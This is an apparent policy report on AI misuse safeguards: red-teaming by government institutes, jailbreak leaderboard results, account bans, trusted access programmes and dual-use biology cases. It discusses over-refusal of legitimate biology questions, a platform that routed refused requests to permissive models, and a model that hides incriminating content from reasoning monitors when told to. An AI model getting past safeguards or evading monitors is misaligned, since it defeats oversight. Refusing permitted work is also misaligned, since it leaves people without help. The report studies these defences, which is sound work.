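### Letting government testers see the defences

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute provide skilled testers who try to break AI safeguards. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued testing after the release.

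Anthropic gave the testers far more access and information than an ordinary attacker would have. They could use versions of the model with none, some or all of its safeguards. They received descriptions of how the safeguards worked, records of known weaknesses and the detailed lists of forbidden requests. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded. A tester who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows that the last change helped and can build on it.

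In one case, a false statement in the text was enough to get past an early classifier, a flaw that Anthropic has since fixed. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, because a patch for that jailbreak alone would have left similar ones working. These findings show what can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how long an outsider would need to discover the same thing, because an outsider starts with much less information.

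The access is risky because a leak of those documents would help real attackers. It is also voluntary, and the public account of the institutes' findings comes from the company they tested.

### Warnings between companies

A banned user can move to another developer's model within minutes, so companies have good reason to warn each other. Anthropic says that when it found weapons developers working on several platforms, it told the other companies so they could act. The Frontier Model Forum gives the largest developers a more regular channel, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats to their models and weaknesses in them. Anthropic also promised to explain its nuclear classifier to the Forum so that other developers could build similar ones with the NNSA.

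AI companies publish some information and share other details with only a few recipients. In the dating-app fraud case, Anthropic published the web addresses and server details that would help any defender. It gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and an account of how the apps had evaded review. Publishing the evasion methods would have shown the studio what to change.

These channels don't reach every AI provider. The Chinese user behind the Takaichi campaign wrote about running Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers, where warning the developer would be useless. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude for military software had also connected it to a model on an internal network. Companies can share what they know about such people, but they would still have a model even if every commercial service banned them.

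### Intelligence from private conversations

Anthropic argues that AI providers will keep learning things about threats that even governments don't know. For example, the defence researcher was working on software to find and suppress an enemy's air defences, and midway through the work changed the standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. A government would normally need a spy or an intercepted message to learn what this user told an American company while asking for help.

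That makes the information valuable, but it also worries people who care about privacy. A US agency doesn't need the usual warrant if a company voluntarily sends it conversations and the law permits the disclosure. Foreigners outside the United States, who are the subjects of most of these investigations, have little protection under the US Constitution anyway.

The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act is poorly suited to an espionage inquiry that lasts months. Another exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, which may cover some misuse of its service. Anthropic and OpenAI don't explain in these reports which exception they use, if they believe the act applies to them at all.

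It also matters whether the company or a government agency starts the search. Anthropic lists "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads and doesn't say whether they include government agencies. If an agency gives a company a suspect's name, and the company reads the suspect's conversations and reports what it finds, the agency has obtained information it would otherwise have had to ask a judge for, even if the company acted freely. The same problem arises if an agency asks a company to leave an account open for continued monitoring. As with compulsory scanning, a defendant could argue that the company had become the government's agent. Publishing how many investigations began with a government tip would show how serious this concern is.

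Claude's records can include information about people who have never used it. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, one exchange contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked by a user with likely links to the Chinese army. Others contained names, email addresses and company data. If the accusation is true, the Chinese companies are to blame for forwarding this material, but Anthropic's investigators still had to handle private information from people who had no agreement with Anthropic.

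Voluntary sharing depends on a company's willingness to help the government, which a legal dispute could weaken. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk. The dispute does not seem to have ended the cooperation, since Anthropic described sharing threat intelligence with authorities in a report published during the litigation.

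### When the accused is a competitor

In its September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI developers of distillation, training a model on another model's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. These developers compete with Anthropic, which would benefit if governments restricted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, describes a similar attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

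OpenAI had a different kind of stake in its June report. One Chinese network was spreading complaints that data centres raise electricity prices, when OpenAI needed more data centres. Another had links to accounts that falsely claimed somebody had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Many Americans sincerely worry about their electricity bills, and the report could make it easier to dismiss them as dupes of a foreign government. OpenAI reduced that risk by calling the debate legitimate and placing both campaigns in the lowest category of a six-point impact scale, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to frighten people.

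Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its accusation false. It is in the best position to know that thousands of fraudulent accounts sent it millions of similar requests. The claim that Alibaba controlled those accounts needs more evidence, and the claim that the copying made Alibaba's models much better needs even more. CyberScoop notes that, in the same week, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of systematic distillation. The agencies' accusation is substantial support if they based it on their own intelligence, but it adds little if they relied mainly on what American AI companies had told them.

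Anthropic could settle such doubts by showing the account records and its reasoning for an attribution to independent investigators bound by confidentiality, who could then publish whether they agreed. This would matter most when Anthropic accuses a competitor, because governments may impose sanctions or export controls based on the accusation.

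## What can be done when legitimate and dangerous research look alike?

Investigators can tell that someone breaking into a ministry's computers is doing something illegitimate, but they may know exactly what a biologist is doing and still be unable to tell whether it is dangerous. Research into how a virus spreads, for example, is called dual use because it can help people make a vaccine or a weapon.

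Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological research projects that used Claude. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries to protect them. Withholding these details seems fair to people who may have done nothing wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the account or ask the scientists for their side.

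### A grant application and a military institute

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted money for gain-of-function research on a virus that infects people. Such research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property.

The classifier had blocked every exchange that Anthropic linked to these requests. The company still investigated further because the researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute, although the application suggested that they were civilians.

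The investigation led to the platform that had been using a zero-retention service to hide life scientists' conversations. The platform had dozens of users, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and routed their traffic through the United States. Its developers described these scientists as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and had built the fallback to another company's model for that reason.

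Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. One test used requests that Claude normally rejects and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

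The virus research also continued. Claude helped edit the resulting papers, which described the changes to the virus in more reassuring terms than the grant application had. Anthropic concluded from the papers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

When users can switch models this easily, a refusal from Claude only forces them to use the best other model that will answer. Anthropic doesn't name the other models or estimate how much they helped, so it is impossible to tell how much the users lost by switching. The warning to the other companies may have been more useful than the ban, since those companies could see the requests that no longer reached Claude.

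### Four projects that the classifier treated differently

In another case, refusals probably did reduce the help a scientist received. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic blocks such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, both from the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It judged that they provided limited uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

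That estimate is Anthropic's own, and someone who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful. The protection also works only while the weakest models remain poor at biology. If a future version of Haiku is as good at biology as today's best models, Anthropic will have to give it the same classifiers.

A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write a grant application for poxvirus research at a laboratory associated with a state. The model wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifier did not block it because the project concerned weakening a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous.

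The other two projects involved toxins. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and then software to design new ones, saying the aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in quarterly progress reports. The vagueness is suspicious, although a scientist might also want to protect an unpublished idea from rivals.

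Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered with either toxin project because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Both projects involved trained researchers working on new compounds. Widening the classifier to cover such work would also interfere with people designing medicines.

Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, so it never had to decide whether their research was acceptable. If they had worked in a country where Claude is available, such as the United States, the company would have needed another reason to ban them.

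The five cases are not a typical sample. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. A ban on everyone connected with these institutions would therefore mainly stop harmless work.

Anthropic argues that researchers linked to these states routinely bypass its controls, often knowing that their work is dual use. It does not treat any of this as evidence that an attack is imminent.

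### Why a classifier cannot read intent

A classifier scores text, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher who send identical conversations get the same score. A careful user who wants to cause harm asks only what a legitimate scientist would ask. Users who announce that they want to hurt people are easier to catch, but as Anthropic points out, they are often not very sophisticated.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a better classifier would not solve this problem:

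$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{legitimate})}$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask advanced questions about viruses has a harmful purpose. If a user writes something that harmful users are 1,000 times more likely to write than legitimate ones, the odds that this user is harmful rise to about 1 to 10. But if the user asks only ordinary virology questions, which both groups are equally likely to ask, the odds stay at about 1 to 10,000, and a better classifier reading the same text can't change them.

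Other evidence can still change the estimate of how likely the research is to be dangerous. Anthropic was concerned about the blocked grant application because of the combination of the science and the military institute. False identities and hidden locations are also evidence, but they are ambiguous because a harmless scientist in a country without access to Claude has the same reason to hide.

Sometimes the user has no harmful intent to detect. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed that their work was basic or defensive. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected to the United States in 1992 and described scientists who learned the programme's real purpose only after a promotion to the inner circle. A scientist in such a programme could truthfully answer every question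 about their intentions and still be helping to build a weapon.

### Where to draw the line

If a company can't tell legitimate users from dangerous ones by what they write, it has to decide which subjects to block for everyone. A wide block hinders medicine, because scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Research on toxic components of snake venom also led to the blood pressure drug captopril. A narrow block would allow this work but would also let through projects like the two on toxins.

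Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that initially blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. Anthropic said it released the model with such a broad block so that people in other fields could start using it at once, because perfecting the classifier first would have delayed everyone by weeks or months.

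In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. If the tests resembled real use, the caution of the first two months had a large downside, because about 85 of every 100 questions that the first version diverted were ones Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer.

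Anthropic gives no matching figure for the dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. It says only that it verified the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model has become less safe as well as more convenient.

The change mainly helps patients, students and doctors, who can now ask about symptoms or lab results. Fable still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their work.

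The company's own results suggest what they are missing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, designed proteins that bind to targets in the body, the first step in developing many drugs. When two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, nearly half worked, compared with 10–15% for typical methods today. At these rates, a laboratory that needed ten working designs would have to test about 20 instead of 67 to 100. The same skill makes AI-designed toxins a worry, so a company can't easily release it for one purpose only.

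A blocked user still gets an answer, because Fable passes the question to Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology and therefore less useful to someone who means harm. This reduces the block's effect on honest scientists but weakens the protection, since Opus 5 is the model that wrote the poxvirus application in an hour.

For a few kinds of research, an AI company's decision to help need not depend on who the user is. In a policy of 20 July, the United States Government (2026) defined areas of life sciences research that nobody should undertake "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", because the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and prohibited federal funding for them. The funding ban has little effect on a foreign institute that takes no American money, but AI companies could use the same definitions to decide what to refuse to everyone. They would still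 have to deal with the much larger body of research whose risk depends on who is doing it and why.

### Checking the user as well as the question

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from the general public. Vetting gives the company evidence that isn't in the conversation.

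To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100,000 legitimate scientists and 10 people with harmful aims want access. If vetting admits 80% of the scientists and 10% of the others, it lets in 80,000 scientists and one dangerous person, and shuts out 20,000 scientists. That is far better than admitting everyone, but the dangerous person now faces weaker safeguards than before, so the company still has to monitor the people it has approved.

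OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for biology and for cybersecurity:

| Programme | Whom it admits | What it unlocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and research purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biological research | A duty to report misuse; OpenAI can suspend access |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind preview | Selected institutions | OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences | Strict controls on which employees can use it |
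| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals and security teams | Fewer refusals of defensive security work | Monitoring for misuse |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on biology | All safeguards in other fields |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted defenders | Mythos and other models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity | Limited to defensive work |

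OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* vets applicants by requiring them to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. The organisation has to confirm that it has internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for detecting insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it considers this necessary, without a refund.

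For GPT-Rosalind, launched in April 2026, OpenAI also wants evidence of a clear public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, the person applying must pass a government ID check. Institutions must give access only to employees with a defined need and withdraw it promptly when that need ends.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the system still blocks anything associated with weapons. OpenAI also still monitors these institutions closely.

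Such checks seem unlikely to have caught the projects in Anthropic's report. The avian influenza researcher, for example, worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. A real institute that employs virologists can prove its identity and show that virus research fits its mission. Controls on insiders help if one employee misuses the model, but not if the institute directs the work. To keep such an institute out, somebody has to assess the government behind it.

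This may be why Anthropic developed its life sciences programme with the US government, which knows more about foreign weapons programmes than a company can. The partnership could also give officials a say in which scientists get the best tools. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't explain what part the government plays in choosing participants, or whether a rejected scientist can find out why.

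Monitoring approved users also depends on having records. Anthropic considers some data retention necessary to identify misuse in biology. This is hard to reconcile with offering zero retention for its Fable models, even if only to approved customers.

OpenAI also argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that trusted access helps defend against biological attacks, because people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need equally powerful tools. It offers access to the model to vetted developers and government partners. Withholding the model from everyone would also slow the work on tests and treatments that would matter most in an outbreak.

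### A wider door in cybersecurity

Security researchers can get access more easily than biologists. OpenAI started its programme for security researchers in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that the company's models could help find and fix software vulnerabilities faster. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what the models can do towards verifying who uses them.

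Individuals can verify their identity automatically. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model OpenAI released for them refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software, the form in which most programs are distributed, without the source code. Defenders need this to examine suspected malware, which rarely comes with source code.

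Anthropic now allows the public somewhat more than it used to. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Fable passes requests for exploits to the Opus models, along with requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled software. Anthropic says the new rules and a more precise classifier reduced interventions per session in its programming tool by about 60%.

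Admitting individuals after an automated check makes more sense in cybersecurity than in biology. Many security researchers work alone, and a program's owner can fix a flaw once someone finds it, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it is circulating. Even so, OpenAI can use an identity check to establish whom to ban, but not what that person plans to do.

### Scientists who can't get in

Fable 5's release drew a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the model would divert questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery at the time, so the researchers who could benefit most from it were among the most restricted.

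The contradiction remained in August, when Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Those working in biology and chemistry could use only the Opus models. In September, only a set of American organisations could use its less restricted Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

The companies largely accept the complaint. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial, and says it puts safety first in dual-use cases. Anthropic says it knew that biologists would be frustrated but thought misuse could be catastrophic. It has promised to improve access, and some exceptions already exist. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the classifiers might qualify for exemptions.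 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that by November life scientists could apply for that model's advanced capabilities through the verification programme.

Some scientists want tighter restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that an international group of more than 100 had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. A virologist who worries about misuse may still be annoyed when a chatbot won't discuss her own experiments.

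Vetting is likely to favour large institutions. A pharmaceutical company already has a compliance department and can easily name somebody to watch for insider threats, but a three-person laboratory may have nobody to spare, and a scientist between jobs has no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI limits its special access programme to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and they apply through their account representatives. These requirements are reasonable for a dangerous capability, but they are a better test of how well an organisation is run than of what its scientists intend.

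Shutting out honest scientists can also make misuse harder to find. Some will do as the virologists' platform did and switch to a more permissive model, perhaps one that nobody monitors. If many of them leave, the company will see less research, both ordinary and dangerous, and will have less to compare a suspicious project with.

One possible improvement would be a single accreditation that several companies accept. A small laboratory would have to prove its identity and purpose only once. The companies could also agree on what to refuse anyone without the accreditation, which would leave fewer permissive models to switch to. However, a scientist whom the accrediting body wrongly rejected would lose access to the best models of all the participating companies, and a weapons programme that deceived it would gain access to them.

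## Why do practitioners say this work stays necessary while models can be jailbroken?

The people who run safety operations argue that companies need so many classifiers, bans and investigators because nobody knows how to train a model that never helps anyone do serious harm. Training makes a model refuse most dangerous requests, but someone who keeps trying can usually get round the refusals, and the most capable models could help that person do serious damage. Software and staff outside the model therefore have to block the answers that training lets through, and find the people seeking them and remove them from the service.

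In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says it thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model that uses deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. It aims to make them slow and laborious to find. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" against biological and chemical weapons because it expects an attacker would need tailored help with many steps and that a single leaked answer would do limited damage.

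The head of Anthropic's Safeguards team wrote in a 2025 recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that the line between beneficial and risky content is thin, so the team has to combine the user's message, the model's answer and information about the account. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), part of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's survey of the field, describes the approach as building defences "on top of an unsafe model".

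ARI, a US policy group, explains in *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* why training falls short. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. No set of examples covers every way of phrasing a request, and the model has limited capacity to store what it learns, so it gets some requests wrong. An attacker can search for those mistakes. Researchers had already found this problem in image recognition, where a few carefully designed stickers could stop a car's vision system from recognising a stop sign. Training a model on known failures helps, but attackers then look for others. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, says his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

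### How easily current models break

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, ran the same attacks against four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques, then 500 guided by an expert.

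| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a jailbreak for Grok cost only $24 for cyberattacks alone. Its cost figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and exclude the work of building it. Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones.

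The zeros don't rule out successful attacks. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations could work. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these attacks are often more powerful. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack of this general kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

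Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, discussed the results on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and said a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found that Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 resisted most but not all automated attacks in tests on 7,826 harmful requests. Those requests covered ten categories of harm, well beyond the weapons and hacking that Anthropic guards most heavily, so the result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's.

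AISI measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a system, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get one to help with biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, with the other. Protection against other harms was much weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These figures are a year old, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since rebuilt their safeguards.

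A model's resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend on which areas its developer chooses to protect. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields. Gleave says this is because every developer started with biology, and safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for customers.

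Ordinary users encounter similar differences between products. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's audit of four chatbots, 145 of 420 multi-message attempts (35%) produced harmful content in full. The rate was 2% for Claude, 5% for Meta AI and 62% for Gemini. The audit covered the harms in Canada's online safety bill, such as encouraging self-harm, but excluded child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. Both this audit and FAR.AI's very different test found Claude hard to break and Gemini easy.

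### How much protection comes from outside the model

The Canadian researchers tested the models through the developer interface and as consumer products. Meta AI did well because a classifier blocks harmful requests before the model responds. Jailbreaks succeeded in 67% of attempts on Gemini's consumer app, so whatever safeguards Google had added to it provided essentially no protection.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers, using prompts that other AI models had written to defeat it and its predecessors. The model refused only 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk biology set. Yet FAR.AI, which tested the product that customers use, found no universal jailbreak in any field. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI chose ones that had worked on its earlier models. But the gap is hard to explain unless the classifiers blocked many of the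 attacks.

### What an attacker gets from a jailbroken model

Leaks would matter less if jailbroken models gave worse answers, but Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't count on this. Cunningham and colleagues did find that disguising requests and answers from a classifier lowered Claude Opus 4's scores on science questions, and researchers at ETH Zurich had earlier measured losses of up to 92% in a model trained to refuse mathematics. But according to The Cognitive Revolution, more recent work at Anthropic found that the loss had almost vanished in newer models. AISI's universal jailbreaks also extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a model with no safeguards.

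Losing control of a model has become more dangerous. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 tasks involving flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

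Outside tests like Irregular's are more persuasive than a developer's view of its own model's capabilities, which could be partly advertising. Evidence of actual misuse is more persuasive still. Gleave cites researchers at Cambridge who found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells had trained one another in jailbreaking. AISI warns, however, that a model's willingness to answer isn't a measure of risk, because the answer may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

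### Why bans matter when classifiers leak

Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt to get past a company's safeguards has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can make 500 attempts without consequences will almost certainly succeed at least once:

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

Now suppose that each failure carries a 20% chance of a ban. On any attempt, the attacker has a 1% chance of success and a 19.8% chance (0.99 × 0.20) of failing and losing the account. Otherwise, the attacker simply tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is therefore:

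$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.198} \approx 4.8\%$$

Each attempt is as likely to get past the safeguards as before, but the attacker's overall chance of success has fallen from 99% to about 5% because an account lasts only about five attempts on average.

The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. With 20 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^{20} \approx 63\%$$

An attacker would need about 94 accounts to get back to a 99% chance. Bans therefore shift the attacker's problem from finding a jailbreak to obtaining accounts, so they work better when accounts cost more. If investigators can link the 20 accounts and close them all after the first ban, the attacker's chance drops back to about 5%.

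Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers sell accounts so cheaply. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, but "everyone I know in China has a Claude account". He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make replacing accounts expensive without requiring anyone to prove their identity. In the example, an attacker loses about 20 accounts for each success, which costs roughly $40 at $2 an account. With a $100 deposit, it would cost about $2,000 if the company kept banned users' deposits. Customers banned by mistake would then lose their deposits as well as their accounts.

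Better classifiers are no substitute for bans. If the chance of success per attempt fell tenfold to 0.1%, an attacker who could make 500 attempts without risking a ban would still succeed 39% of the time. With the same 20% risk of a ban per attempt, an attacker with 20 accounts would succeed about 10% of the time.

The calculation treats attempts as independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may then succeed nearly every time, leaving few failures to trigger a ban. The company then has to detect the successes through offline monitoring before the attacker has collected all the answers they need.

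A 20% chance of a ban per failure would also be harsh on harmless users whose requests the classifier blocks. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for knowledge with both good and bad uses. Before banning anyone, it may monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of requests or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

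### Why layers protect less than multiplication suggests

Security specialists call the use of several imperfect safeguards defence in depth. ARI gives the usual arithmetic for it. If five layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through:

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

If five layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through. In a real system, the layers tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose that each layer still stops 90% of all attacks, but 2% of attacks use an approach that none of the layers recognises. The layers stop virtually all of the rest, but about 2,000 attacks in 100,000 now get through instead of one. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would still score 90%.

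Attackers make this worse by looking for such an approach and reusing it once they have found it.

Layers share blind spots when a company trains them on the same examples or writes them around the same list of forbidden subjects. Gleave points out that probes carry a similar risk, because several defences may rely on the same activations. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline tools so that they are less likely to fail together, but it doesn't publish a measure of how well this works. The most reliable evidence comes from attacking the whole system at once, as the red-teamers did with Constitutional Classifiers.

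Account checks are useful partly because they rely on evidence other than the text of a request. A cleverly worded request may get past both the model and a classifier that reads the text, but it doesn't hide a payment card that the company has seen before. A reseller, however, can defeat several account checks at once.

If Gleave could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. He says attackers can usually jailbreak a model but struggle to stop it from discussing the harmful task while it thinks. This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors, so it may not apply to ordinary misuse.

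### The models that nobody can monitor

Capable open-weight models may limit what this work can achieve, because anyone can download one. AISI says basic techniques can remove such a model's refusals with few resources. The user can switch off any separate monitors, and the developer can't fix copies already on other people's computers. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

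Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. In July 2026 AISI reported that the cyber skills of recent open-weight models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Astra, a closed model, came out in September 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027.

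AISI replies that delaying attackers is still worthwhile. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. During those months, software companies can use the strongest models to fix flaws, and governments can prepare.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on who has to adapt. A large software company may fix a flaw within days. But some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates, according to Gleave, so a delay of four to seven months would leave them exposed. He is more pessimistic about biology, where nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist a virus, though a few extra months might help with tests and treatments.

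Another remedy is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work on proteins. In October 2026 it reported that filtering their training data was effective and selective, but that someone determined to restore the missing knowledge might be able to do so with further training.

Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Filtering also removes information that defenders would have used.

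Gleave is optimistic about filtering and notes that OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss models. He says other developers hesitate because they don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI can repeat the training of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000 and of a much larger one for about $2 million, so independent researchers could test the method without a big company's budget.

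### Moving to a less careful company

Attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model can try another company's chatbot. The relay that sent virologists' refused requests to other models did this automatically. FAR.AI argues that the whole industry's safety therefore depends heavily on whichever accessible leading model has the weakest safeguards. If so, Anthropic's safeguards may push some misuse to Grok and Gemini, where Anthropic can no longer see it.

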